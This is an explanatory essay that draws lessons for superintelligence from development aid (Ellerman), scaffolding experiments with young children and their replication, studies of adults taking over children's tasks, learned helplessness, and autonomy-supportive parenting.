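# When help undermines self-reliance: lessons from parenting and development aid for superintelligence

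## The question and the terms it needs

Help can get people what they need, and it can leave them better able to get it for themselves. Parents, teachers, therapists and aid donors mostly want both, and people in each field have long argued about what to do when the two conflict. Some warn that generous help makes people dependent on the giver. Others reply that people who lack the basics cannot learn to do much for themselves until somebody provides those basics.

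Bathing in a care home shows the conflict on a small scale. A resident who can still wash himself does it slowly, and an assistant could do it for him in far less time. *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants*, a study of care homes in Hunan Province, China, reports that staff took over because they had too few colleagues and too many residents. One assistant, who looked after six people, could manage walking practice once a week at most, with the residents taking turns. Taking over gives a better result that day, since the resident is clean and the assistant can move on to the next room, but the harm comes later. Margaret Baltes and Hans-Werner Wahl found that carers in long-term institutions often treat older people as needing support whether or not they do. According to *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, which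 summarizes their research, this treatment can create the need.

The assistant could remedy this by holding back, but a resident who really cannot wash himself learns nothing from sitting in a cold bathroom. When does holding back build ability, and when does it only do harm?

Writers on artificial intelligence have raised the same question about superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Such a system might solve most human problems and leave people unable to solve any. The question is especially relevant to coherent extrapolated volition, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence act on what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together, because such people might want to solve some problems themselves.

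Self-reliance is the ability to do or obtain something without the helper, now or later. The definition includes "obtain" because few people sew their own coats, and someone who can earn enough to buy one is self-reliant about coats. It includes "later" because a three-year-old is self-reliant about almost nothing and should not be. The definition implies that we can test self-reliance by removing the helper and seeing what the person manages. Results that people achieve while the help continues are weak evidence of it.

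### Four ways of withholding help

People who recommend withholding help may have any of four policies in mind, and the bath is enough to tell them apart.

One is fading, which means reducing help step by step as competence grows. The assistant washes the resident's back and legs, then only his back, then stands by with a towel. The philosopher David Hawkins, whom Ellerman quotes in *Helping self-help* (2007), similarly described teaching as a loan. The teacher lends the learner extra equipment for a step the learner could not take alone, and the learner repays the loan by taking over the equipment and becoming his own teacher.

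Refusing help from the start is different, as when the staff of a care home tell each new resident to wash himself or go unwashed. Refusal takes no effort from the helper, and it can work only if the person already has what the task requires.

Ending help abruptly looks like refusing it from the outside, because no help comes in either case. But the person losing help has adapted to it. If staff bathe a resident for a year and then suddenly stop, he has arranged his life around their help and may have forgotten how to manage without it.

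The phrase "tough love" does not distinguish between these policies. Ellerman, a former World Bank adviser who has written a general theory of helping, used it in 2007 for giving no assistance at all. Krimerman (2008), in *Autonomy and/Or Economic Development*, a review of Ellerman's book, quotes him using it for pushing a young bird out of the nest, but reports that he meant a limit of perhaps eight to ten years on a job, after which the worker would help to found a spin-off firm. That limit gives the worker years of notice, which a nestling does not get. Evidence that one of these policies works is not evidence that the others do.

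The remaining policy is to give a tool or a hint instead of the finished result. Ellerman's *External Assistance to Autonomy* (2025) takes an example from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, in which a father has ten minutes to teach his child the meanings of English words. He can explain a handful of words or show the child how to use a dictionary. The child who is shown the dictionary knows no new words at the end of the lesson, but the father's ten minutes no longer limit how many the child can learn. Hints can work similarly. Ellerman's *Helping People Help Themselves* (2004) quotes the mathematician George Pólya, who distinguished "outside help", a step that appears from nowhere, from "inside help", a question that the pupil could have asked himself and may ask himself next time.

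This last policy can take the helper more time and effort than doing the job. In Hunan, supporting a resident's independence meant explaining each step repeatedly, staying close for safety, steadying the equipment and cleaning up afterwards, which is why hurried staff gave it up. A tool can also replace a skill as thoroughly as a person can. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers on virtual navigation tasks, and those with more lifetime GPS experience had worse spatial memory when they had to find their way without it. Dahmani and Bohbot retested only 13 of the drivers three years later, and correlations in groups this small are weak evidence that GPS use caused the worse memory. Still, GPS leaves its user less to do than a dictionary does. The child has to look the word up and make sense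 of the entry, whereas the device works out the route and the driver only has to turn when told.

### Helper and doer

David Ellerman spent ten years at the World Bank, where in the late 1990s he advised the chief economist, Joseph Stiglitz, and wrote speeches for him. The Bank's mission statement began by committing it to helping people help themselves. Ellerman began a background paper on that idea for future speeches, and it grew into a book arguing that the Bank mostly does the opposite.

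Ellerman begins by distinguishing the helper, who offers assistance, from the doer, who is meant to act. The helper may be a parent, teacher, foundation or development bank. He chose the word "doer" to exclude passive recipients, and he counts thinking as doing.

A helper wants the doer to do something in particular for the doer's own reasons, but any reward or pressure the helper adds supplies a reason from outside. If the help matters much, it is unclear in what sense the doers are helping themselves, and if they really are, the helper's role is unclear. Ellerman calls this the fundamental conundrum of helping. He takes his term for the goal of helping, "assisted self-reliance", from Uphoff, Esman and Krishna, three scholars of rural development. The philosopher Leonard Nelson had posed the same puzzle to educators, asking how outside influence can bring a person to the point where outside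 influences no longer determine what he does.

The paradox is strongest for motives, because rewarding people for acting of their own accord defeats the purpose. It is much weaker for skills, since the father in Ashby's example plainly increases what his child can do, from outside and in ten minutes. Ellerman accepts that autonomy does not require isolation from outside influence, and his practical advice is all about how to help. Which ways of helping have which effects is therefore a question of fact that can't be settled by reasoning about the paradox.

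### Overriding and undercutting

On Ellerman's account help fails when the helper's will takes the place of the doer's, and this happens in two ways.

To override is to help by imposing the helper's plan and incentives on the doer. Ellerman pictures the doers in a maze and the helper in a helicopter above it, calling down directions and adding carrots and sticks. His main example is World Bank lending for policy reform, where a single loan may carry more than a hundred conditions and the Bank releases the money in stages as the government meets them. The government then adopts the policies to get the loan. The economist Albert Hirschman had described how officials in this position keep their doubts to themselves on the day of the agreement, then carry it out half-heartedly or sabotage it. Ellerman thinks that even a good policy is unlikely to last once the money stops if the government adopted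 it only for the money, so he rejects the usual defense of such loans, which is that the policies are good.

To undercut is to help in a way that removes the doer's reason or occasion to act, whether or not the helper has any plan for the doer. Ellerman does not object to relief after an earthquake, which meets a need that the victims did not cause. But if relief continues for years on the sole condition that people need it, it begins to reward them for staying in need. He calls this moral hazard, an insurers' term for the carelessness of people whose policy covers every loss. The economist James Buchanan had analysed a similar problem as the Samaritan's dilemma, in which a helper who cannot credibly refuse gives the recipient a reason not to try. Ellerman adds that charity can also undercut people psychologically, by confirming their belief that they could not manage alone.

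He treats the two mechanisms as one, but their effects differ once aid stops. If aid has only weakened people's incentive to act, they should start to act again. If they have lost confidence or skill, they may not, and stopping the aid leaves them worse off than before it began.

The assistant in the care home undercuts too, though more to keep to a timetable than out of benevolence. Ellerman sees the same pressure in aid agencies, where staff have to show their superiors a job well done and the surest way is to do it themselves. Overriding and undercutting can also occur together. George Pullman, the American railway-car manufacturer, built his workers a town with a gymnasium, libraries and parks, and required them to live there and pay him rent. When he cut wages in a depression but not rents, they went on strike, and he was baffled by what he saw as their ingratitude.

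Ellerman's two don'ts follow directly: do not override the doers' capacity for self-help, and do not undercut it. Ellerman adds two dos. The helper should start from where the doers are, which means, for instance, training local people to do a job even if they do it badly at first, provided they have some way of learning from it, in preference to bringing in outsiders who do it well. The helper should also see the world through the doers' eyes. Teachers at the first Citizenship School, which prepared Black adults in the American South to read, wrote down a story that a pupil told and then taught the pupil to read it. (The 2004 draft of the book lists a third do, respect the doers' autonomy, which sums up the rest.)

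Money can fit these rules if it follows a motive that already exists. Ellerman's example is a parent who gives a daughter 100 dollars when the bus fare to visit her aunt and uncle is 50. If she may spend the money on anything and still buys the ticket, she wanted to go and the money only made it possible. If the gift depends on the trip, the parent is paying her to visit. Ellerman says that funding whatever people are already trying to do works on day one, but by day two people have heard that money is available and start designing projects to attract it.

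### Between full aid and none

Ellerman's compromise also comes from insurance. Full cover encourages carelessness, and removing cover to prevent this would also remove the benefits of insurance. Insurers instead leave customers with part of the risk, through co-payments (a share of each bill) and deductibles (the first part of any loss).

Matching funds are aid's version of the co-payment, since the helper pays only if the doers put in a substantial share. Second-stage funding is its version of the deductible, since the doers pay for the first stage of a project themselves and the helper joins at the second. Both are meant to show that the doers want the project for its own sake. Ellerman also wants a time limit on aid that fills a gap in a project's budget. He cites a 1952 memo in which Robert Marjolin, whom he calls the French architect of the Marshall Plan, worried about the effect of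 prolonged American aid on European willpower.

The weakness of this compromise is that a village's contribution depends on its means as well as its motivation, so a village that cannot raise its share may want the well as much as one that can. Some economists believe in a poverty trap, in which people below some level of assets slide back while people above it can climb unaided. They would say that Ellerman's devices turn away the very people whom a large gift could help to start climbing. The UN Millennium Project, under the economist Jeffrey Sachs, argued in 2005 for a "big push" of investment on these grounds. Ellerman replies, citing Hirschman, that a country able to plan and absorb such a push would hardly be underdeveloped. This is a fair reply about governments, but less obviously so about a poor family that needs a cow.

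### What the theory rests on

Ellerman collected his principles from eight thinkers in different fields, not just aid, including John Dewey on education, Carl Rogers on psychotherapy, Douglas McGregor on management and Saul Alinsky on community organizing. He calls this method triangulation. He also names parent and child as another pair of helper and doer. He claims that good helpers in all these relationships face the same problem and reach similar answers, though not that the relationships are the same. If he is right, findings about parents can help explain how donors should act, and vice versa.

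His argument that aid rewards need is about aid to adults, so comparing it with parenting requires care. He quotes Kant's attack on governments that treat their subjects as a father treats his children. Kant's objection depends on the subjects being adults, and it does not apply to a father caring for his children. A helper may owe a two-year-old things that would be condescending to give a finance ministry.

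Ellerman's evidence is mostly quotation, history and analogy. The agreement among his eight thinkers counts for less than it seems to, since he chose them partly because they agree. He argues from history that development went best in East Asia, where aid agencies had little part in it, and badly in Africa, where they concentrated their efforts. The same pattern would appear if donors simply went where growth was already failing. He doesn't regret the shortage of numbers. *Comments by David Ellerman* separates "transactions", which an organization can count, from "transformations" within the doer, which it cannot, and he thinks that counting pushes helpers towards the wrong kind of help, as when teachers teach to the test. He has a point, but this argument also protects his theory from contrary evidence. That matters because the theory has large practical consequences. *Helping People Help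 Themselves* (Ellerman 2005), the finished book, called for a drastic reduction in development assistance.

Krimerman, who admired the book, pressed him for examples and learned that they are common, since any parent who backs off and lets a child make mistakes is one, but that nobody can copy them as a recipe. Krimerman also noticed that the book offers no evidence for its claim that cooperatives survive only if their members create them unprompted.

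Still, parts of the theory are specific enough to be proved wrong. If giving undercuts self-reliance, people who once got something free should later do less to get it for themselves. Ellerman allows that handing things out may "work" for narrow tasks like vaccinating children, but he calls free mosquito nets a simplistic model for aid in general. If paying for behaviour overrides people's own motivation, the behaviour should fade when the payments stop. People who had to contribute should also end up more able than both those who received everything and those who received nothing. Krimerman predicts instead that some gifts, and even some impositions, gradually make people more self-reliant.

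## Tutoring three-year-olds with wooden blocks: the scaffolding experiments

If doing things for people makes them less able, a tutor who leaves a child something to do should teach more than a tutor who does everything. Psychologists began to test this in the 1970s with a construction toy that was too hard for small children to build alone. To test self-reliance, an adult helped the child build the toy, somebody took it apart, and the child then tried to rebuild it without help.

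The psychologist David Wood designed the toy, a pyramid of 21 wooden blocks, and describes it in *Aspects of teaching and learning* (Wood, 1986). It has five square levels, each made of four equal-sized blocks, and a single block on top. To build a level, the child pushes the peg on one block into the hole in another, and if both blocks face the right way, two half-pegs meet to form a new peg. The other two blocks join in the same way to form a new hole, and the new peg fits into it. Every peg fits every hole, and every level fits on every other, so there are many ways to go wrong. Four-year-olds cannot build the pyramid without help, but after good teaching they can do most or all of it alone.

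### What the tutor did

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, watched one tutor teach a wooden-block task to children aged three to five. They described the tutor's help as scaffolding, meaning temporary support that lets a learner do what is just beyond them. The tutor takes charge of the parts the child cannot yet manage, so the child can concentrate on the rest.

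Stone (1998), in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, lists the six kinds of help identified in the experiments. To keep the child going, the tutor wins the child's interest, steers the child back to the goal and keeps frustration down. To make the task easier to grasp, the tutor reduces the number of choices, points out the features that matter and demonstrates a good solution. In *The Why?*, a 2002 lecture, Wood recalled mothers who reduced the choices by resting a hand over a block so that it would not distract the child. A tutor can also hold the first finished pair of blocks while the child makes the second, because a child who tries to add a third block to a pair soon gets stuck.

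Stone points out that Wood, Bruner and Ross used "scaffolding" differently from builders, who need the same scaffolding again when they put up a similar house. The tutor was supporting the child's understanding of how to build the pyramid, so the child should need less support each time.

This help depends on the child knowing what a good result looks like, because hints about how to reach a goal are of little use to a child who cannot recognize it. Three-year-olds usually took apart constructions that did not resemble the tutor's and almost never took apart ones that did, so they could recognize the goal before they could build it themselves.

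The 1976 paper gave teachers useful terms for six kinds of help, but observing one tutor cannot show which of them, if any, made the children more capable.

### The link to Vygotsky

Teachers now usually learn about scaffolding together with the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the gap between what a child can do alone and what the child can do after instruction. Two children who do equally badly alone may gain very different amounts from teaching. Vygotsky considered the capacity to learn from others central to intelligence. Jean Piaget's theory gave teachers a smaller role because it held that children build their own understanding, and a teacher can only supply suitable materials and help them notice contradictions in their thinking.

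Wood, Bruner and Ross did not mention Vygotsky. Stone thinks he influenced them anyway, since Bruner had written the introduction to the first English translation of Vygotsky's *Thought and Language* in 1962. Courtney Cazden, an education researcher, made the link explicit in 1979 and extended the metaphor from one adult with one child to a teacher with a whole class. Bruner and Wood later accepted the connection, though it added no evidence that scaffolding works. The two ideas fit together because Vygotsky had been vague about what a teacher should do in the zone of proximal development, and scaffolding was one answer.

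### A rule for giving help

In 1975 Wood and David Middleton asked mothers to teach their four-year-olds to build the pyramid, using any method they liked, and told them the child would have to build it alone afterwards. To compare the mothers, the researchers sorted every instruction by how much control it took away from the child.

| Level | What the tutor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts in general terms | "Now you make something" |
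| 2 | Says what to do or look for | "Get four big blocks" |
| 3 | Points out the material | Points to the blocks the child needs |
| 4 | Prepares the next move | Turns a pair so that its hole faces the peg |
| 5 | Demonstrates | Joins the blocks while the child watches |

The children who did best alone tended to have mothers who consistently gave more help as soon as the child failed and less in their next instruction after the child succeeded. Wood calls such help contingent because it depends on what the child has just done, and researchers call this pattern the contingent shift rule.

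The rule might guide a tutor through the bottom layer of the pyramid as follows. The tutor starts at level 2 by asking for four big blocks. The child fetches them, so the tutor drops to level 1 and invites the child to make something. The child pushes two blocks together the wrong way round, and no new peg forms, so the tutor goes back up to level 2 and tells the child to find the blocks that have half a peg. The child picks up the wrong one, so the tutor points to the right ones (level 3). The child cannot line them up, so the tutor turns one until its hole faces the peg on the other (level 4). The tutor would demonstrate only if the child failed at this point, but the child pushes the blocks together and finishes the pair. For the next pair, the tutor only points. If the child manages that, the tutor asks for the two pairs to go together, without pointing. If that works too, the child begins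 the next layer with only a word of encouragement.

The rule is simple but hard to follow, because the tutor has to remember how much help came before the child's last move, judge whether the move succeeded and respond within seconds. Wood reported that an experimenter he and his colleagues had trained followed it only about 85 per cent of the time. Tutors also have to resist the urge to step in. Wood remembered a class of students watching a film of babies who were too young to grasp the objects in front of them. The students sat on the edge of their seats, and he thought they wanted to reach into the film and hand the objects over. The care assistants in Hunan took over because they were short of time, but these students seemed to feel the urge without any time pressure.

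The mothers' results do not show that the rule works, because a mother may find the rule easier to follow with a quick child, who would have done well alone however she taught.

### The 1978 experiment and its replication

In 1978, Wood, Heather Wood and Middleton ran an experiment to separate the effects of the teaching from those of the child. An adult worked one-on-one with each of 32 three-year-olds, eight in each of four groups. One group received contingent help. In the demonstration group, the adult gave only the most explicit help, and in the verbal group, the adult only talked. In the swing group, the adult alternated between the most and least explicit help from one block to the next, regardless of how the child was doing. Afterwards each child tried the pyramid alone, and the contingent-help group did significantly better than the other three.

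*We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, by the education writer Hendrick, gives extraordinarily large effect sizes, between 3.25 and 5.69 standard deviations. The average height difference between men and women is about two. With a gap of 3.25, the average child in the contingent group would outperform more than 99 per cent of the comparison group. Another weakness, which Stone noted in 1998, is that nobody had tested the children before the teaching began.

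A few later experiments had similar results. Stone describes one by Pacifici and Bearison in which 29 three-year-olds worked on puzzles. Children helped by an experimenter who followed a fixed scale of prompts improved more than children whose mothers helped as they saw fit, but the difference may have come from who helped rather than how. Day and Cordon made a cleaner comparison. They taught 64 third graders a problem about a balance scale, and the half who received scaffolded teaching learned faster and retained more. By 2002 Wood could cite about 20 studies of scaffolding and contingent tutoring, which he thought confirmed the theory fairly well.

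None of them repeated the 1978 experiment itself. Nienke Smit of Utrecht University and her colleagues did so in 2021 and 2022, and FORRT's atlas entry *An Experimental Evaluation of Four Face-to-Face Teaching Strategies* lists theirs as the only replication. *What it takes to tutor* (Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of toy and randomly assigned 285 three-year-olds to the same four conditions, about 70 in each, compared with Wood's eight. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which prevents them from choosing the analysis that gives the best result after seeing the data. They used several trained tutors at 26 locations, and the people who scored the recordings did not know which condition a child was in.

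The tutors spent about as long on teaching as the 1978 experimenter had, and followed their instructions about as accurately, 68.9 per cent of the time against 70 per cent. (Smit and colleagues give the 70 per cent figure for 1978, but Wood gave 85 per cent in 1986.) But when the children worked alone, the contingent group did no better than the others in how much of the pyramid they built, how efficiently they built it or how independently they worked. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit each of two hypotheses, strongly favoured the hypothesis of no effect.

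In the replication, children whose tutor had demonstrated the steps did as well alone as children whose tutor had been careful to leave them as much as they could manage. This counts against the view that doing things for people always leaves them less able. But every child received some teaching, so the result cannot show that teaching was useless. The children also tried the same toy soon after a single lesson, so the experiment could not detect a habit of waiting for help, which might take months to form.

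### Why the effect disappeared

The most obvious explanation is the small number of children. With eight in a group and no test beforehand, the livelier or more capable children may have landed in the same group. Small studies also tend to exaggerate effects, because only a very large difference is statistically significant with so few children. Hendrick reports that the demonstration, verbal and swing groups had nearly the same results in 1978 and in the replication, and only the 1978 contingent group stood out. Those eight children made far more attempts, and he suggests they may have been more motivated or more confident.

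Luck in assigning the children probably doesn't explain a gap this large, though. If the four methods were equally good, two groups of eight would differ by at least 3.25 standard deviations less than once in ten thousand tries, according to an ordinary statistical test. The experimenter may have given the contingent group an advantage, since she had to know which method she was using with each child and may have been more encouraging when she used the one her colleagues expected to work. This is a guess, but it would explain why those children kept trying.

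Another explanation is that the rule is too mechanical. It ranks all help on a single scale of control, although a tutor who talks a child through every movement may leave the child less to do than one who silently points. It also requires the tutor to judge whether each move succeeded or failed, which is often unclear. Hendrick describes children in the replication who were shy and slow to start, which may or may not be failing, and others who asked for more help straight after getting some. Wood had run into the same difficulty when a tutor suggested one step and the child did a different but useful one. He thought the tutor should follow the child unless the steps have to come in a particular order, but he admitted that it is very hard to change one's aim mid-lesson.

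These are good reasons to doubt that the rule helps much, but they do not explain the 1978 result, because that experimenter was following the same rule.

Smit suggested that the children's age may explain the result. In her team's experience, the older three-year-olds did much better than the younger ones, the children's language varied widely, and many lost attention. A child who isn't paying attention to the tutor will hardly notice how carefully the help is adjusted. When Smit wrote to Wood about the result, he replied that the world small children grow up in has changed a lot, though he still thought preschoolers should be able to learn the task. But if children had changed, the other three groups should have done worse than the same groups did in 1978, and they didn't. The result leaves open whether contingent help works for older children. The mothers in the 1975 study taught four-year-olds,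 and Day and Cordon studied third graders.

### Thirty classrooms

Most teachers have many pupils at once, which makes it harder to fit help to each one. One of Smit's co-authors had already tested contingent help in Dutch secondary schools, in an experiment published in 2015 with 30 social studies teachers and 768 pupils aged 12 to 15. The pupils studied the European Union for five lessons in groups of about four. In training, 17 of the teachers learned to find out what a group understood before helping it, to check that they had judged correctly, and to check afterwards what the pupils had learned. They also reviewed recordings of their lessons with the trainer. The other 13 taught the same lessons without the training.

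The training raised the share of teachers' responses that were contingent from about 50 per cent to about 80 per cent by the last lesson, while the untrained teachers stayed between 30 and 40 per cent. It also unintentionally increased the time groups worked alone between visits from five minutes to about ten, compared with less than four in the untrained teachers' classes. According to the researchers, groups waited longer because finding out what a group understands takes more time than telling it the answer.

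Help that was more contingent did not raise scores on either of the two tests. But on the multiple-choice test, once the researchers adjusted for how hard pupils said they had worked, the results depended on how often the teacher came round. Pupils gained more from less contingent help when the teacher came often, and more from contingent help when their groups worked alone for long stretches. The researchers suggest that pupils who get poorly fitted help understand the material only superficially and keep needing more help, which does little harm if the teacher soon returns, while pupils who get well-fitted help can carry on without it.

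If that is right, contingent help matters most when the helper is about to leave, which is the situation a test of self-reliance is meant to create. But the evidence is thin. The pattern did not appear on the other test, and on the multiple-choice test it depended on adjusting for effort, which the teaching may itself have changed. The researchers also assigned schools to the two conditions alternately, in the order they agreed to take part, rather than at random. The clearest result was that pupils liked contingent help better, however long they had worked alone.

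### When to step in

In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit says that scaffolding works less well than people believed, not that it fails. She also says that teachers received it as a simple step-by-step plan, though it depends on the timing and amount of help, which nobody yet understands well.

Fading remains a goal, because a learner is not self-reliant until the help can stop. Parents fade their help without any training. Stone describes mothers in southern Mexico who gave their daughters less hands-on help as the girls got better at weaving, and mothers who gave their babies fewer cues in games such as rolling a ball as the babies learned to play. Such studies show that adults respond to a child's progress, but not that fading caused the progress. In the replication, only the contingent group's tutors faded their help according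 to how the child was doing, and that group had no advantage.

Researchers lack a rule for when the helper should act. The contingent shift rule sets how much help to give next, but the tutor can apply it only after judging that the child has failed and is no longer just thinking. Wood came to see timing as the harder problem. "I used to think this was a relatively straightforward issue, but not anymore," he said in 2002 about whether and when to intervene. He doubted that anyone could say in advance how long to let a particular learner struggle.

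He had met the problem when he and Heather Wood tried to build a computer tutor. The commercial programs they looked at stepped in after a fixed time or number of wrong answers, however the learner was getting on. The Woods' program instead offered contingent help only when the learner asked for it. But research on how children seek help suggests that those who know less are, on average, less likely to ask when they are in trouble, and make less use of the help they get. A tutor who waits to be asked may therefore wait longest with the children who need help most. Smit told Hendrick that teachers should put up with the discomfort of watching a child struggle, but should not walk away.

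## Adults who take over and parents who support autonomy

The adults in the scaffolding experiments were trying to teach, and the children then worked alone on the same toy. But adults often finish a child's task just to get it done. In *Children persist less when adults take over* (2021), the psychologist Julia Leonard and her colleagues tested how this affects a child's willingness to try a different task.

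### Ten seconds to solve a puzzle

In the second of their studies, 90 children aged four and five worked on two hard puzzles with an adult. For 30 of them, the adult waited about ten seconds and then solved the puzzle. *How Kids Learn the Power of Persistence*, an Association for Psychological Science guide for psychology teachers, quotes the adult as saying, "Hmm … this is hard, why don't I just do it for you?" The adult taught another 30 children how to solve the puzzles, and did neither with the remaining 30. The researchers then timed how long each child kept trying to get a toy out of a box that was impossible to open.

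| What the adult did with the puzzles | Average time the child spent on the box |
|---|---|
| Solved them for the child | 57.7 seconds |
| Taught the child | 111.0 seconds |
| Neither | 106.0 seconds |

The children whose puzzles the adult had solved gave up about twice as quickly as the others. But the five-second gap between children who had been taught and those who had received neither a lesson nor a takeover is too small to mean anything. The experiment is a reason for adults not to take over, but it gives no reason to think that teaching makes a child more persistent than leaving the child to work.

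Leonard's team also tried presenting the takeover as taking turns, as children do in games. This might have helped because taking a turn does not imply that the child has failed, but it made no significant difference. It may still have a modest benefit, but parents cannot count on a friendlier description to undo the effect of taking over.

The box task measured persistence, which is only part of self-reliance. The researchers did not measure learning, so the children who watched an adult solve the puzzles may have understood them as well as the other children did. Because the box could not be opened, a child lost nothing by giving up early. But giving up early does harm when the task is possible, because a child who stops after one minute never finds out that she could have opened the box in two.

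Another limitation is that the adult told the child the puzzle was hard, so some of the effect may come from that remark rather than the takeover.

### What the child may conclude

When an adult finishes a child's puzzle for her, she could reasonably conclude "I cannot do this", because the adult knows more about puzzles and gave up on her after ten seconds. She could also reasonably conclude "someone will do it for me", which leaves her confidence intact but makes her own effort seem pointless.

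Leonard and her colleague Reut Shachnai allow for both in *Dyadic Decisions About Effort* (2026). They argue that children cannot and should not persist at everything, so a child has to choose where to put her effort. She considers whether she can do the task and whether trying is worthwhile, and adults influence both judgments. The teaching guide adds a third possible message, that tasks like this one are not important for the child.

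Ellerman's account of undercutting likewise includes both lost confidence and lost incentive. The 2021 experiment cannot show which of the two led children to give up early, but researchers could test this by telling half of the children that nobody would help them with the box. Children who had been waiting for help should then try for longer, while those who had lost confidence should still give up early.

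Watching an adult succeed does not in itself seem to discourage children. In a 2020 study by Leonard, Garcia and Schulz, preschoolers watched an adult try to get a marble out of a puzzle box. The children tried hardest themselves when the adult had worked at it for a long time and then succeeded, especially if the adult also told them that the best thing to do with something tricky is to keep trying. An adult solved a puzzle in front of a child in both experiments, but the adult with the marble showed that effort pays off, while the adult who took over cut the child's effort short.

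The effects may also build up over time. The guide gives the example of an imagined three-year-old, Hana, who struggles with the zip of her winter jacket while her father waits at the door. If he zips it for her, she may decide that she can't do zips. Next time she waits for him to do it, so he decides that she isn't good at zips yet and does it again. Each draws a fair conclusion from the other's behaviour. Nobody has yet shown that families get stuck this way, but researchers still can't simply compare children whose parents take over with children whose parents don't, since some parents take over because the child has already stopped trying.

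### Learned helplessness and its reversal

Psychologists have studied giving up in animals for much longer. In the 1960s, two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania discovered by accident that dogs given 64 electric shocks, each paired with a tone, later failed to learn to escape shocks by jumping a low barrier, which other dogs learn very easily. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, students in the same laboratory, designed an experiment to find out why. Some dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each of these dogs had a partner that received the same shocks at the same moments but could not stop them. A third group received no shocks. Afterwards, the dogs that had controlled the shocks learned to jump the barrier as well as the dogs that had received none, but their partners failed to learn.

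Seligman and Maier concluded that the partners had learned that nothing they did mattered, and called this learned helplessness. They defined control by comparing the chance of an outcome if the animal acts in a certain way with the chance if it does not. If the two differ for any action, the animal has some control over the outcome. If they are equal for every action, it has none.

This definition also fits a takeover. If an adult will solve the puzzle after ten seconds regardless, the probability that it gets solved is close to one whether the child works on it or looks out of the window. On the original theory, it makes no difference that this outcome is pleasant. Seligman and Maier predicted that animals given food regardless of what they did would later be worse at learning to obtain it. If that were right, it would be the strongest scientific support for the idea that gifts breed passivity.

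Maier and Seligman later concluded, in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), that their theory of learned helplessness had got things backwards. Passivity is an animal's unlearned response to a prolonged bad experience, but the animal can learn that it has control.

Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, set out the evidence, mostly from rats that could end tail shocks by turning a wheel. Prolonged shock strongly activates a group of brainstem neurons that release serotonin, which leaves the rat passive and fearful. If turning the wheel works, part of the prefrontal cortex detects that the rat is in control and damps this response. When the researchers silenced this part of the cortex, rats turned the wheel as well as ever but ended up as passive as rats that had no control. When they activated it in rats that could not stop the shocks, those rats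 later escaped normally.

The new account also explains why helplessness wore off after two or three days. The brainstem neurons stay oversensitive for only a few days. If the animals had learned a general lesson about the world, their helplessness would probably have lasted longer.

The benefits of having control can last for weeks. Rats that had been able to stop shocks were protected a week later against the effects of losing a fight, and rats that had this control at 35 days old still benefited 56 days later. But female rats got no protection, even though they learned to turn the wheel that stopped the shocks as well as males did. They were apparently turning it out of habit, using a brain circuit that does not track whether an action causes its result.

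All this gives less reason to worry about takeovers than the phrase "learned helplessness" suggests. Having a friendly adult finish your puzzle is not a prolonged bad experience, so the revised theory does not apply to it. Experiments on people are a little closer to the children's situation. According to *Assessing the relationship between the human learned helplessness depression model and anhedonia*, people who had heard loud tones they could not control, or faced unsolvable problems, later showed difficulties like those of the animals. But their problems stayed unsolved, whereas the adult solved the children's puzzles. Leonard's results are easier to explain by what the children inferred than by stress.

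The revised theory is more relevant to withholding help. If the experience of control protects an animal, then a helper who steps back benefits a person only if that person can succeed. Someone who can't succeed has no control over the outcome, like the dog whose partner had the panel.

### Less pressure, the same attention

The best-known advice on what parents can do instead of taking over comes from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. The theory holds that people have basic needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness, meaning closeness to others. Autonomy here means acting willingly, in line with one's own values. *The Moderating Role of Vertical Collectivism in South-Korean Adolescents' Perceptions* describes its opposite as feeling forced to act, think or feel in a particular way.

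Autonomy support is parenting or teaching that encourages a child's initiative by providing reasons, choice and structure. Parents who practise it try to see the child's point of view, offer choices that suit the child's age and explain their rules. Controlling parents use pressure instead. *Where Do the Cultural Differences in Dynamics of Controlling Parenting Lie?* distinguishes open pressure, such as hitting and verbal hostility, from subtler kinds, such as shaming a child or withdrawing love.

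Supporting a child's autonomy does not mean leaving the child alone. In 1989 Wendy Grolnick and Ryan interviewed parents of primary-school children and rated them separately on autonomy support, structure (clear rules and expectations) and involvement (interest and time). Because these three qualities are separate, a parent can reduce the pressure on a child without reducing the guidance or attention. Firm rules count as control only if the parent enforces them with threats, guilt or similar pressure.

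Hana's father could do several things instead of closing the zip himself. He could wait in the car, which would end the takeover but also his involvement. He could stay and tell her that she is disappointing him, which would be controlling. Or he could explain that the jacket has to be closed because it is cold outside, ask whether she wants him to start the zip, and hold the bottom of the jacket while she pulls. He would then be setting a limit and helping, while she does the part she can do.

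Autonomy support looks much like scaffolding, which fits the help to the child's skill, but it tries to protect the child's willingness to use that skill.

Autonomy support also differs from training in self-reliance, and people often confuse the two. A girl who happily asks her father to close her jacket is acting autonomously, even though she can't work the zip herself. Evidence that autonomy support is good for children therefore bears on self-reliance only if willing children go on to practise and learn. Some findings suggest that they do. *Parental Autonomy Support, Parental Psychological Control and Chinese University Students' Behavior Regulation* cites research in which children persisted more at solving problems on their own after working with autonomy-supportive mothers than after working with controlling ones. This is better evidence about self-reliance because the mothers were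 no longer helping, but children who persist may also give their mothers less reason to take control.

### How strong the links are

*Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting* (Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues, 2024) combined 238 studies with more than 126,000 participants in 38 countries. Ryan co-wrote it, so it is not an independent test of his theory, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

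They found a correlation of 0.30 between parents' autonomy support and children's well-being, measured by life satisfaction, vitality and good mood. Psychological control, meaning pressure through guilt, threats or withdrawn love, had a correlation of 0.26 with ill-being, measured by depression, anxiety and bad mood. These are moderate links by the standards of psychology. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.30 means that a child whose parents are more supportive of autonomy than average has about a 60 per cent chance of above-average well-being, compared with 50 per cent if there were no link.

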